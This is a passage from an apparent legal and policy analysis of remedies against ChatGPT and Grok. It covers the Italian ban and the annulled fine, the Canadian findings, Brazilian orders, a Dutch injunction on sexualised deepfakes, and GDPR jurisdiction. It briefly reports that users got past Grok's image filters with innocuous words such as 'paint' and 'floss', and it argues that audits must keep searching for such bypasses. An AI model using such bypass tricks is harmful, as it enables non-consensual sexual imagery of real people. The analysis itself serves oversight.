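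| A legal basis other than contract for training on users' data | Chose legitimate interests | Found that OpenAI could not show it had chosen any basis before it started |
| An age gate, then a plan for proper age checks | Asked for dates of birth, then hired the company Yoti to check ages | Reduced the fine because of the age gate |
| A public information campaign, with content agreed in advance | Placed newspaper advertisements and an interview without the Garante's agreement | Fined OpenAI for disobeying the order |

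The ban led OpenAI, in less than a month, to build an objection and deletion form for users across Europe and change how it justified training on their conversations. A letter asking for the same changes probably wouldn't have worked as fast.

The Garante's intervention did little about what ChatGPT said about people. Only the correction condition dealt directly with false outputs, and it let OpenAI offer deletion if correction was impossible, so the Garante lifted the ban while ChatGPT was still making false statements about people. Keeping ChatGPT offline until it stopped inventing facts would have meant an indefinite ban, which would have been hard to justify when most of its uses had nothing to do with real people.

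The balance is different for a service whose main use is harmful, because the public loses almost nothing if an authority bans it completely. In 2025 the Garante provisionally restricted one such service, the undressing app Clothoff, whose operator is a company in the British Virgin Islands.

Making the operator obey is difficult. OpenAI wanted to return to the Italian market and protect its reputation, but the operator of an undressing app may not care about either. In December 2025, after restricting Clothoff, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali was still warning people about using it, which suggests that it did not expect the order to have made the app unavailable.

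### The Italian fine

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros. Given that ChatGPT's false statements were among the reasons for the ban, it's natural to assume that the fine punished them, but it didn't. The Garante treated the inaccuracy as a continuing breach and passed that part of the case to Ireland's authority, because OpenAI had since set up its European base there. The fine covered other matters:

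| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| Legal basis, transparency and age checks, treated as linked | €9,000,000 |
| Disobeying the order to run an information campaign | €5,680,000 |
| Failing to notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach | €320,000 |

More than a third of the total was for the campaign. OpenAI had placed its advertisements and an interview with its chief technology officer in Italian newspapers before the Garante approved the content. When the Garante complained, OpenAI also offered television and radio messages, but the Garante doubted they would reach enough people.

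OpenAI denied that it had been negligent, saying that it was a small research organisation that had never planned to run a major consumer service, and that it had improved its practices once ChatGPT became popular. The Garante replied that a company must comply before it starts processing people's data, whether or not the product later succeeds. It called OpenAI's negligence serious, which seems right given that the company had released ChatGPT to the public.

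The fine was 1.58 per cent of OpenAI's 2023 turnover of about 948 million euros, or roughly six days' revenue. The maximum for the most serious breach was 4 per cent, about 38 million euros. A fine of the size imposed may deter a small company, but one growing as fast as OpenAI could treat it as a cost of launching early. The Garante found that the breaches had given OpenAI a competitive advantage.

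The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet to tell people about their rights to object and to have data erased, with content that the Garante had to approve first. The campaign could have helped people who had never used ChatGPT and didn't know that OpenAI held information about them. But an Italian court later annulled the fine, so the case ended without a penalty or a ruling on whether ChatGPT's false statements were lawful.

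### What OpenAI promised in Canada

The Canadian investigation of ChatGPT took three years and ended in negotiation. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial partners made ten joint recommendations. OpenAI disagreed with their findings and said it already complied with the law in most respects, but it described measures it had recently taken and offered new ones.

| What the offices recommended | What OpenAI had done or promised |
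|---|---|
| Stop collecting training data from sources full of personal information, such as social media and forums | Had built a tool to mask personal details in training data, but its new commitments did not include dropping these sources |
| Obtain valid consent from people in Canada | Promised clearer notices to users, which do not reach people whose data comes from the web |
| Untrain the models, or show why this is impossible | Had retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
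| Measure how accurate ChatGPT is about people, and tell users in the interface | Had developed accuracy tests and web search, and promised a link to a help article |
| Link every personal detail to a source, or mark it as unsupported | Pointed to the web search feature |
| Set time limits for keeping personal data | Had adopted retention policies, and promised controls on old datasets kept as a scientific record |

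The offices acknowledged that OpenAI's commitments "vary in many respects" from their recommendations. They asked whether each commitment met the intention behind the recommendation, and the federal office decided that the commitments together did. It called the complaint "conditionally resolved", meaning that it accepts the outcome as long as OpenAI keeps its commitments.

This conclusion was generous, because the measures that probably help most, such as masking personal details and searching the web, were already in place when OpenAI negotiated its new commitments. These commitments were mostly explanations for users, plus better data exports and a test of a safeguard for public figures' children. But OpenAI introduced some of the earlier measures during the investigation, which may have prompted them. In *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2026),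 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada credits the company with significantly limiting the personal information it uses to train new models.

The provincial authorities were less satisfied. Those in British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI had not obtained consent for the web data used to train its models, and could not obtain it. Taken at face value, this means ChatGPT breaks the law in both provinces and will continue to do so whatever notices OpenAI adds. Both authorities can order OpenAI to stop, but neither did. Quebec's authority also left the consent complaint unresolved. It recommended that OpenAI stop training on users' conversations unless they opt in, and reserved the right to issue orders later.

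The authorities may have been reluctant to issue an order because the obvious one would have removed ChatGPT from their provinces. OpenAI had also disputed British Columbia's jurisdiction, so any order there would probably have led to a court case. But the authorities have left OpenAI with no instruction to do anything about what they found to be a continuing breach of the law.

The other weakness is that the offices rely largely on documents from OpenAI for their view of the current ChatGPT. They tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 themselves, and the new measures apply only to later models. OpenAI must send them quarterly reports with "corroborating evidence" until it has met all its commitments, the last of which fell due in early November 2026.

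A commitment can come with a clearer penalty for breaking it, as a case unrelated to AI shows. On 3 December 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) published a letter in which Meta promised to improve how users recover hacked and disabled accounts. The Office paused its investigation and will drop it only once Meta has done everything it promised. Meta has promised only "reasonable efforts", but if it falls short, the Office can give it 30 days to fix the problem and then resume the investigation. In OpenAI's case the findings are already public, and the federal office's main remaining threat is a court application.

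### What the companies behind Grok refused

The federal office was firmer with X Corp. and xAI. Having found that they lacked both consent and an appropriate purpose for sexualised deepfakes, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada made five recommendations:

| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine in all products until the companies can show that their safeguards work | Refused |
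| Set up a formal process within six months for anticipating privacy problems in new products | Accepted, though the companies said they already had one |
| Provide an annual audit by an independent third party, with statistics on how well the safeguards work, until the problem is fully resolved | Accepted |
| Show within six months that they look for deepfakes regularly, not only after a scandal | Accepted |
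| Report within three months on plans for clearer warnings and better risk assessments | Accepted |

The companies refused only one recommendation, the suspension, which was also the only one that would have stopped the images at once. They argued that it was unnecessary because they had introduced further safeguards. xAI said its software had become better at rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing, and that people without a subscription could no longer make pictures in the Imagine tab of the Grok app. It was also testing a system that considers the context of a request.

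The Office welcomed these measures but pointed out that the companies had described what the safeguards would do without reporting any results. The companies said the measures "will improve" detection and that xAI "aims to improve" prevention. The Office therefore left the complaint unresolved. The companies also promised quarterly reports with statistics, which may eventually give the Office the evidence it asked for, but the Office cannot force them to suspend the tool in the meantime.

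### Why "approximately half" proves little

In March 2026 X Corp. told the Office that the measures it and xAI had taken since December had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by approximately half. The Office was not persuaded, because users could still make and share the images on X and X Corp. had not given the total that had fallen by half. xAI provided no figures for the standalone app.

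Without the starting total, a reduction by half doesn't show how many violations remained. It would leave 900,000 if X Corp. started from the 1.8 million sexualised images of women that The New York Times estimated for the nine days up to 8 January, but only 63 if it started from something like the 126 posts it removed after reports from Canada. The dates also matter, because a fall from the peak in early January could still leave more violations than before the "Edit Image" button existed.

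Even with a total and dates, the figure would not show whether the safeguards worked. The number of violations a company records is the product of several things:

recorded violations = requests for images × share seeking a sexualised deepfake × share of those that get past the safeguards × share of the resulting images that the company detects

Only the third factor measures the safeguards. Limiting image generation to subscribers reduces the first, and the second may fall when a craze passes. The fourth depends on how hard the company looks. Very different changes can therefore produce the same result:

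| What changed | Recorded violations | Actual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Users made half as many requests, and the safeguards stayed the same | Half | Half |
| The company detected half as many, and nothing else changed | Half | No change |
| A quarter as many requests got past the safeguards, and detection doubled | Half | A quarter |

The last row shows that X Corp. may even have understated its progress. But the company has the numbers that would settle this, and it had every reason to provide them if they were good. AI Forensics had to work from outside the company, but its samples were more informative because they gave dates and a definition for the fall in pictures of people in minimal clothing after the January restrictions.

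An independent audit could measure the third factor directly. If an auditor made 3,000 attempts to get a sexualised deepfake, using pictures of people who had agreed to the test, and every attempt failed, the auditor could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.1 per cent of such attempts succeed. At 200,000 attempts a day, roughly the rate at which @Grok was producing sexualised images of women in early January, up to 200 pictures a day could still get through.

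An audit's result would hold only for attempts like the auditor's. In December, users got past Grok's filters with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss", and an auditor who hadn't thought of those words would have scored Grok too highly. For an audit to be useful, the auditor has to keep looking for new ways past the filters and report both the number of attempts and the share that succeeded.

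### Brazil tested Grok itself

Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, tested the platform itself instead of relying on X's account. Its inspectors had already run repeated tests when consumer and children's groups complained in January 2026, according to its technical note on Grok. On 20 January the agency, federal prosecutors and the consumer protection bureau Senacon jointly recommended that X immediately stop Grok from generating sexualised images of real people without consent, according to IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil*.

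X replied that it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts. But the Brazilian authorities said, in a statement reported by TRT World, that checks found users could still make sexualised deepfakes with Grok. X's figures concerned pictures Grok had already made and did not show whether it would make more, which is what the authorities wanted to know.

In February they turned the recommendation into an order. X had to prevent such images in every version of Grok and send documents within five business days proving that its measures worked. Prosecutors also demanded monthly reports on how many posts were removed and accounts suspended, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National data protection authority, federal public prosecutors office and national consumer secretariat*. X risked fines and legal action if it disobeyed.

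The order came within weeks of the first recommendation, but enforcing it has been slower. *Brazil's probe into Grok AI deepfakes to reach preliminary decision by June* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that by April X had sent mostly its own unsupported statements. The ANPD does not appear to have announced its preliminary decision by early December. Meanwhile, a 2026 decree has given the agency another basis for acting by setting specific duties for companies on intimate images made with AI. The agency scheduled compliance checks for June and July.

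### The Dutch injunction

The GDPR also allows victims and campaign groups to go to court without waiting for an authority to act. Offlimits, the organisation behind the Amsterdam case against Grok, did so in February 2026 after concluding that regulators were moving too slowly, according to Tech Policy Press. It had a ruling by 26 March.

xAI told the Amsterdam court that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and had tightened its safeguards in January, the Cyprus Mail reported. Offlimits answered with screenshots showing that Grok would still sexualise a photograph of a real person. The court held that the companies had failed to show that their measures worked, as Golunova explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (2026). Like the Canadian office, it left the companies to prove that their safeguards were effective, but it could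 also give them an order.

The Dutch court banned the companies from generating or distributing images that fully or partially undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok can still make unlawful images. The companies must also explain to Offlimits in writing how they have complied. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of 100,000 euros for every day it fails to comply, up to 10 million euros, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026).

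This order is more precise than anything the data protection authorities have achieved. It prohibits a specific output without restricting the rest of the image editor. Offlimits can easily check compliance by testing Grok with a photograph of a volunteer, and it has a financial reason to keep testing because under Dutch law the penalties go to the party that won the order.

A company that ignored the order completely would reach the maximum penalty of 10 million euros after 100 days, and the penalty would then stop growing unless Offlimits returned to court. No filter is perfect, so the ban, taken literally, could penalise a company for a single picture that got past excellent safeguards. A court would then have to decide how much failure counts as disobedience. The ruling is also preliminary.

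In a similar case in Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok to stop it from making sexualised images of her (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, July 2026). The court could rule without waiting for the ICO to finish its own investigation.

### Deleting or retraining a model

The most drastic remedy is to make a company delete its model. US regulators have done this with older kinds of AI. In 2021, for example, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition software it had developed with users' pictures. No authority in the ChatGPT and Grok cases has ordered a company to delete or retrain a generative model.

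The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 confirms that if a company developed a model with unlawfully processed data, a European authority can impose a fine or a temporary restriction, or order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If the company can't erase only that part, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. Any such order has to be proportionate, and the authority can consider whether the company could fix the problem in another way, such as retraining.

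The Opinion also covers models that were trained unlawfully and are already in use. If such a model still contains personal data, the original breach can make its later use unlawful too, depending on the case. Another company that adopts the model should check appropriately how the developer trained it. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach doesn't affect the later use.

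Of these cases, the Canadian one came closest to deletion, with a recommendation that OpenAI untrain its models or show why it couldn't. OpenAI did retire the models that broke the law, but only because newer ones had replaced them. The offices also recommended that OpenAI use personal information to train future models only with valid consent. That was much more demanding than deleting an obsolete model, and OpenAI did not promise to do it.

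Deleting a model punishes unlawful training, but it isn't a good remedy for harmful outputs. Deleting Grok Imagine would have stopped its deepfakes, but also every harmless edit. A replacement trained on lawful data could still undress someone in an uploaded photograph, and a new chatbot could still falsely accuse real people of crimes. Deletion makes more sense for a model built specifically to undress people, because little of value would be lost. But if the developer has published the weights, the order won't remove other people's copies.

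### Whether the orders survive in court

Canadian courts have recently supported authorities that issued binding orders. In 2021 the authorities in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta ordered Clearview AI to stop collecting pictures of people in their provinces without consent and to delete those it had. Clearview, which had built a facial recognition service from billions of photographs on the web, fought all three orders. The Alberta Court of Appeal ruled in December 2026 that the company had breached the province's privacy law, after similar decisions in Quebec and British Columbia earlier that year (Mach, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*). The Alberta ruling came five years after the orders, and an AI developer might replace its model several times in that period.

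The federal commissioner's route is slower still because the court case has to come before any order. In 2019 the commissioner's office found that Facebook had let an app pass on users' data without valid consent, in the affair involving the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook rejected the recommendations, and the commissioner went to the Federal Court in 2020. He lost there in 2023 but won on appeal in 2024, and Facebook took the case to the Supreme Court. The case was still pending in late October 2026, according to the Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled since. The case concerns what counts as meaningful consent, so the judgment could also affect the AI cases.

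The Privacy Commissioner of Canada has asked for the power to issue orders and impose penalties, but has not gained any new powers. The federal government's AI strategy promises to modernise PIPEDA, and in June 2026 the government introduced a bill with safety rules for social media and chatbots. That August, the commissioner still had to go to court for a binding order in the Google case. Because the commissioner could not issue binding orders, X Corp. and xAI could refuse to suspend Grok Imagine without breaking one.

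### The remedies compared

The table rates each remedy by what happened in these cases. A remedy is precise if it stops the harmful output without affecting lawful uses.

| Remedy | Speed | Precision | How easily others can verify it | Survival in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban: ChatGPT in Italy | 10 days after the bug | Low, since the whole service went offline | Easy for the ban, harder for the conditions | Barely tested, because the Garante suspended it after 12 days |
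| Fine: OpenAI in Italy | 19 months after the ban | Low, since none of it was for false statements about people | Easy | Annulled |
| Negotiated commitments: ChatGPT in Canada | 3 years | Fairly high, but the promises were modest | Hard, since most evidence comes from OpenAI | Untested, because OpenAI agreed to them |
| Recommendations and audits: Grok in Canada | 5 months | High for the audits, lower for the suspension | Good, if auditors publish totals as well as percentages | No binding force without a Federal Court order |
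| Authorities' order: X in Brazil | Weeks | High | Good, since officials tested Grok themselves | Apparently untested |
| Court injunction: xAI and X in the Netherlands | Under 2 months | High | Good, since the claimant can test Grok | Preliminary ruling |
| Deletion of a generative model | Not yet used in these cases | Very low for a general-purpose model | Hard, since copies may remain | Untested |

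## Which country's authority can act

The court that annulled the Garante's fine decided only that Italy's authority was the wrong one to judge the case, not whether OpenAI had broken the law. Most companies that run generative models serve people all over the world from one country, so a dispute about an output can raise three preliminary questions: whether a country's law applies to a foreign company, which authority may decide the case, and whether anyone can enforce the decision. An authority may have the power to decide a case under its own country's law and still be unable to collect a fine.

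### When the GDPR applies to a foreign company

Article 3 of the GDPR covers foreign companies in two main ways. If a company has an establishment in the EU, meaning some real activity through a stable arrangement such as an office, the GDPR applies to any processing it does in the context of that establishment's activities, wherever its computers are. A company with no establishment in the EU must still comply if it processes data about people there in connection with offering them goods or services, even free ones, or with monitoring their behaviour in the EU.

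The Chinese AI company DeepSeek told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, in January 2025 that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. By 30 January its app was no longer in the app stores, but its website still worked, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was clearly offering its service to people in Italy. Under the GDPR's preamble, a website being accessible in a country isn't enough to show that a company is offering its service there, but DeepSeek had also distributed an app in Italy.

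It is less clear how Article 3 protects people who don't use the service. Suppose the schoolteacher lives in France, and a chatbot run by an American company with no European office invents a conviction for her. The GDPR applies if the company offers its service to "such data subjects in the Union". The company could argue that "such data subjects" means the people whose data it processes, and that it never offered her anything. The better reading is that the company offers a chatbot to people in the EU and processes her data to answer one of them. OpenAI disputed in a Rome court that this part of Article 3 applied to it from ChatGPT's launch, but the court did not rule on this.

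### One lead authority for the whole EU

If a company has its main or only establishment in one EU country, Article 56 makes that country's authority the lead for the company's cross-border processing. This arrangement, called the one-stop shop, spares the company a separate investigation in every member state. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They can object, and the EDPB settles any dispute that remains. In a case about WhatsApp, the EDPB made Ireland's authority impose a much larger fine than it had proposed, according to PPC Land.

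The other authorities can still take provisional measures in an emergency under Article 66. They can also handle a case that substantially affects people only in their own country, unless the lead authority decides to take it. The false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who lives in Trondheim, seems to fit that exception well (Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR). But the model behind the story is used across Europe, and an order to fine-tune it would affect all its users, so there was also a good reason to send his complaint to Ireland.

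A national authority can sometimes act under a law other than the GDPR. In November 2026 the Garante fined Meta's Irish company 805 million euros because the Facebook app had accessed photographs and videos on Italian users' Android phones without specific permission, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İtalya Verileri Koruma Kurumu, Meta'ya 805 milyon avro ceza kesti*. Panetta writes in *The Garante's recent 805M euro sanction on the ePrivacy Directive* that the fine shows the EU's ePrivacy rules, which protect communications and the contents of people's devices, are enforceable in their own right. Those rules have no one-stop shop. They would rarely help with outputs, though, because a chatbot can generate a false claim that someone committed a crime without accessing that person's phone.

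### The Rome judgment

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it released ChatGPT, so every national authority could act against it. That changed while the Italian case was under way:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 20 March 2023 | A bug exposes the titles of some users' conversations |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland |
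| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues its emergency order |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante notifies OpenAI of the alleged breaches |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's authority formally recognises OpenAI Ireland as an establishment under the GDPR |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI 15 million euros |
| 18 March 2026 | The Court of Rome annuls the whole decision |

The Garante knew that Ireland had become the lead authority. It sent Ireland the breaches it considered ongoing, including ChatGPT's inaccuracy, and kept those it considered finished before 15 February 2024. It argued that the rules on competence at the time of a breach should decide who punishes it.

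The Court of Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) rejected this division. The GDPR does not say what happens when a company acquires an establishment in the middle of a case, so the court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, any pending case passes to the new lead authority, and only a final decision settles which authority is competent. The court held that the Garante had opened its case lawfully but should have handed over all of it in February 2024.

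The Garante pointed out that the opinion says it "mainly" concerns continuing breaches. The court read the word as a remark about frequency, since a company is more likely to move its base during a long breach. It also thought the Garante's distinction reversed the proper order, because a judge would have to examine the substance of each breach to decide whether the authority had been entitled to examine it.

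OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, and the court decided only this one. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models, whether its privacy notices and age checks were adequate, or whether the fine was too high. Each side paid its own costs because the question was new.

As further support, the court cited two Italian Supreme Court decisions that had upheld the Garante's powers over companies with a presence in Italy, and noted that OpenAI had none. This is hard to reconcile with the court's earlier statement that the Garante could act against OpenAI before February 2024. If the Garante always needed a company to have a presence in Italy, it could not have acted then either.

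### Whether a company can escape by moving

*Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026) makes the sharpest criticism, arguing that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment, and OpenAI had no recognised establishment when the finished breaches occurred. Ireland may therefore be unable to act on them either, which would leave no authority able to do so.

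The GDPR's definitions support this argument. Article 56 covers "cross-border processing", which Article 4(23) defines as processing in the context of the activities of one or more establishments in the EU. The data breach shows the difficulty best. A company must report a breach within 72 hours of learning about it. PPC Land puts the deadline at three days after 20 March 2023, and OpenAI Ireland did not exist until the fourth day.

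Christakis and Monga use DeepSeek to illustrate what the Rome court's reasoning could lead to. A dozen European authorities are investigating the company separately because it has no establishment in the EU. If it set one up and had it recognised a month before one of those authorities issued a fine, that fine and all the other pending ones would fail under that reasoning.

A company that wanted to change which authority handles its case by setting up a European headquarters would have to plan ahead. A letterbox company isn't enough, because the EDPB said in a 2024 opinion that a company's European headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it makes the decisions about processing and can have them carried out. OpenAI waited almost eleven months between setting up its subsidiary and getting it recognised. But the Garante took nineteen months to get from its emergency order to a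 fine, so a company that starts early enough could still have its headquarters recognised before an authority fines it.

The main argument for the ruling is certainty. If a final decision is the cut-off, anyone can tell from the dates which authority is competent, and two authorities are less likely to claim the same case. The other authorities that had opened cases about OpenAI's conduct sent their files to Ireland. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm reads the judgment as moving the file to Ireland with the allegations intact.

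The Garante's distinction between finished and continuing breaches would also be hard to apply to outputs. A tool takes seconds to make a sexualised deepfake, so that breach is finished almost at once, but the tool's ability to make another continues. Italy could claim authority over the first and Ireland over the second, using the same evidence. Even so, a clear date does not seem to justify a rule that might leave some breaches with no authority able to act. As Christakis and Monga suggest, the EU's highest court could settle the question if a national court referred it.

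As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's Supreme Court, according to PPC Land, but no appeal appears to have been made public since. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment.

### What Ireland has done

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened ChatGPT cases in 2023, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Polish case followed a complaint by the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about biographical details ChatGPT had invented. By March 2026 none of these authorities had published a final decision about the launch period. Ireland's authority doesn't appear to have announced a final decision about OpenAI by early December. noyb still listed Holmen's complaint as pending in November.

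The Irish authority has moved faster on training data. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed within weeks to stop permanently. It also persuaded Meta to pause its training on European users' posts for nearly a year, and the Cross-Border Data Forum credits the authority with substantial changes to Meta's plans. In both cases, the authority could ask the company to stop one identifiable activity. Complaints about false answers are harder to resolve because nobody can turn off only a model's errors about people.

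### Developers with no main establishment in the EU

A developer with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national authority can investigate it. The law firm ADVANT Nctm warns that such developers may face parallel and fragmented proceedings. A national authority can act quickly in these cases, as Italy's Garante did when it restricted DeepSeek, but its order applies only in its own country.

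Article 27 usually requires a developer of this kind to appoint a representative in the EU for authorities and individuals to contact. In July 2026 the Garante fined the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI 158,000 euros, partly for appointing one late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. A representative does not count as an establishment, so appointing one does not bring a company into the one-stop shop. Having a representative also does little to improve an authority's chances of collecting a fine. In 2021 an English court held that a claimant could not sue the representative instead of the company.

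The UK left the one-stop shop when it left the EU, so the ICO can investigate X's Irish company without waiting for Ireland's regulator. The ICO also named the American company xAI in its inquiry, and did not explain why it had chosen both. The most likely reason is that X's Irish company runs the platform where the pictures spread, while xAI built and operates Grok. If the ICO had investigated only one of them, that company could have blamed the other, and the ICO might have ended up with an order against a company that couldn't change the model.

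Ireland's inquiry names only X's company. If xAI is itself a controller and has no main establishment in the EU, other European authorities may be free to investigate it over Grok's own app and website. Under the EDPB's guidelines, joint controllers cannot share a main establishment, so xAI could not rely on X's.

### The Canadian test

PIPEDA has no equivalent of Article 3. Canadian courts apply the Act to a foreign organisation if there is a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. In *A.T. v. Globe24h.com* (2017), the Federal Court applied it to the operator of a Romanian website that republished Canadian court decisions and charged the people named in them for quick removal. The court held that the operator needed no physical presence in Canada, because communication over the internet happens "both here and there".

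ChatGPT's connection to Canada was easy to show once people there could use it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial partners relied on ChatGPT's users and paying subscribers in Canada, the terms of service that applied to them, and the personal information that crossed the border in both directions. OpenAI reported several million monthly active users in Canada in January 2024.

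OpenAI objected to the Canadian privacy regulators' jurisdiction over the period before 30 November 2022, when it had not yet released ChatGPT and had no staff or office in Canada. It had collected training data in that period, so if the objection had succeeded, much of the regulators' case about collecting information without consent would have failed. They could still have examined ChatGPT's answers.

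The offices replied that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly with information about people in Canada or from Canadian sources, and that this development was "inextricably connected" to the later commercial release. They added that OpenAI had kept the datasets and was still training models on them.

The second reply is stronger because it concerns something OpenAI continued to do after the launch. The first is too broad on its own. Any large collection of web text contains information about Canadians, so if that were enough, almost every developer in the world would have to follow PIPEDA, even one that never offered its model in Canada. The link to a Canadian launch avoids that result.

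Quebec's authority also held that an invasion of privacy occurs where the person concerned lives, which helps people who don't use chatbots. On that view, a false answer about a teacher in Montreal harms her in Montreal even if the user who reads it is in Paris.

OpenAI also argued that British Columbia's office and the federal one could not both have jurisdiction, because the province's statute does not apply where PIPEDA does. The offices replied that a federal order exempts organisations from PIPEDA for what they do within British Columbia, and that legislators had designed the two statutes to fit together. The province's appeal court had recently accepted British Columbia's role in another joint investigation, into Clearview AI.

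### Clearview and the problem of collecting

Clearview, the American facial recognition company, has repeatedly lost disputes over jurisdiction. An Alberta court held in 2025 that the province's commissioner could act because Clearview had chosen to do business there and had collected information about Albertans, some of it from websites with servers in the province. British Columbia's appeal court ruled against the company in 2026, but as of May its request to appeal to the Supreme Court of Canada was still pending.

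Neither province had imposed a fine, so they stood to gain only the company's compliance with their orders about pictures of local people. A database of faces scraped from the web seldom records where each person lives, so an outsider can hardly tell whether the company has complied.

In the British case, the ICO fined Clearview about £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete its data about people in the UK. A tribunal overturned both decisions in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security bodies, whose activities it considered outside the law's scope. In October 2025 a higher tribunal held that the law did cover Clearview's own processing. It sent the case back for a decision on the rest of the appeal, so the ICO still had no right to immediate payment.

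Even a final judgment might not have led Clearview to pay. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's public penalties, so an authority has to find company assets within its reach. Several EU authorities have also fined Clearview, including the Garante, which fined it 20 million euros. noyb complained in October 2025 that the company ignored such decisions.

OpenAI was much easier to reach. The Court of Rome suspended the fine only after OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full 15 million euros, payable on first demand, so the Garante could have collected quickly if it had won. A company that wants to keep selling subscriptions in Europe has good reason to provide such a guarantee. But a European base doesn't make collection fast. PPC Land reports that, by noyb's count, Ireland had collected only 0.6 per cent of the fines it had issued against large American technology companies,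 with billions of euros still under appeal.

### Whether an order can apply worldwide

An authority that can enforce its order still has to decide how far the order extends. France's authority, the CNIL, wanted Google to apply successful de-listing requests to every version of its search engine, and fined it 100,000 euros in 2016 for refusing. Google had offered to hide the links from anyone searching from the requester's country.

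In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's highest court held that EU law does not require search engines to de-list links worldwide. Many countries have no right to de-listing, and countries balance privacy against access to information differently. Google had to remove the links from all EU versions of its search engine and take measures that prevented, or at least seriously discouraged, people in the EU from finding them through other versions. But EU law doesn't prohibit a worldwide order, and a national authority may make one after weighing the person's rights against freedom of information. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, had not done that weighing, and a French court annulled its fine against Google in 2020.

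The Court's reasons apply less strongly to many chatbot outputs. The links in the French case could lead to true information that people elsewhere had a right to read. Hardly any country recognises a public interest in an invented murder conviction or a sexualised deepfake of a private person. An authority could therefore more easily justify a worldwide order against such outputs than against a true but embarrassing answer about a politician.

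Courts in one country may refuse to enforce an order made in another. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, in a dispute about stolen trade secrets. Google went to a federal court in California, which blocked enforcement of the order in the United States.

The territorial reach of an order also depends on the remedy. Companies usually use the same model weights in every country, so if an authority orders a company to fine-tune its model, the change will affect users everywhere unless the company runs a separate copy. A company can limit an output filter to one country. An authority that wants to stay within its own territory will therefore tend to choose a filter, even though a filter leaves the cause of the error in place.

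An order can draw the line in different places:

| The order protects | What the company has to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users in one country from seeing the output | Where the user is | The output can return from abroad |
| People who live in one country from being described or depicted | Who they are and where they live | The company often can't tell |
| Everyone, everywhere | Nothing about location | Foreign courts may not enforce it |

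The Amsterdam court limited its order by where the person depicted lives, banning Grok from generating images that undress people who live in the Netherlands. A photograph doesn't reliably show where someone lives, so xAI can comply safely only by refusing to undress any real person without consent, wherever they live. Full compliance with the Dutch order would therefore protect people everywhere.

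A company that blocks by user location usually starts with the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. It looks up the address in a database that matches addresses to countries, and may also check the country of the user's payment card, telephone number or app store account. In January 2026, X said it would use location to stop Grok from making pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where such pictures are illegal.

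The simplest way to get round a national block is a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a request through a server in another country so that the company sees the server's address instead of the user's. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting round blocks increased. Removing an app from stores restricts access even less. Some Italians who had already installed DeepSeek's app still got answers from it, according to Dataconomy's *The first stone Italy blocks DeepSeek over data privacy concerns* (2025).

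A block based on users' location can also miss people who reach the model through another business's product. The product sends its API requests from the business's server, so the developer may see an address in Virginia when the person asking is in Milan. The developer would have to make its business customers pass on each user's location, or apply the block to all of them.

These leaks matter more for pictures than for search results. If Google hides a link from people in France, a determined user with a VPN can still find it, but most of the teacher's neighbours won't. With a deepfake, someone in a country without the block needs to make the picture only once. After they post it, her neighbours can see it without a VPN.

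## Whether the rulings set standards for how models behave

A ruling that binds one company in one country could still affect chatbots everywhere if other developers followed it when building their own models. When the ChatGPT findings came out, Canada's privacy commissioner said he expected them to "inform and advance the privacy-protective design" of other AI products (Dufresne, 2026, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*).

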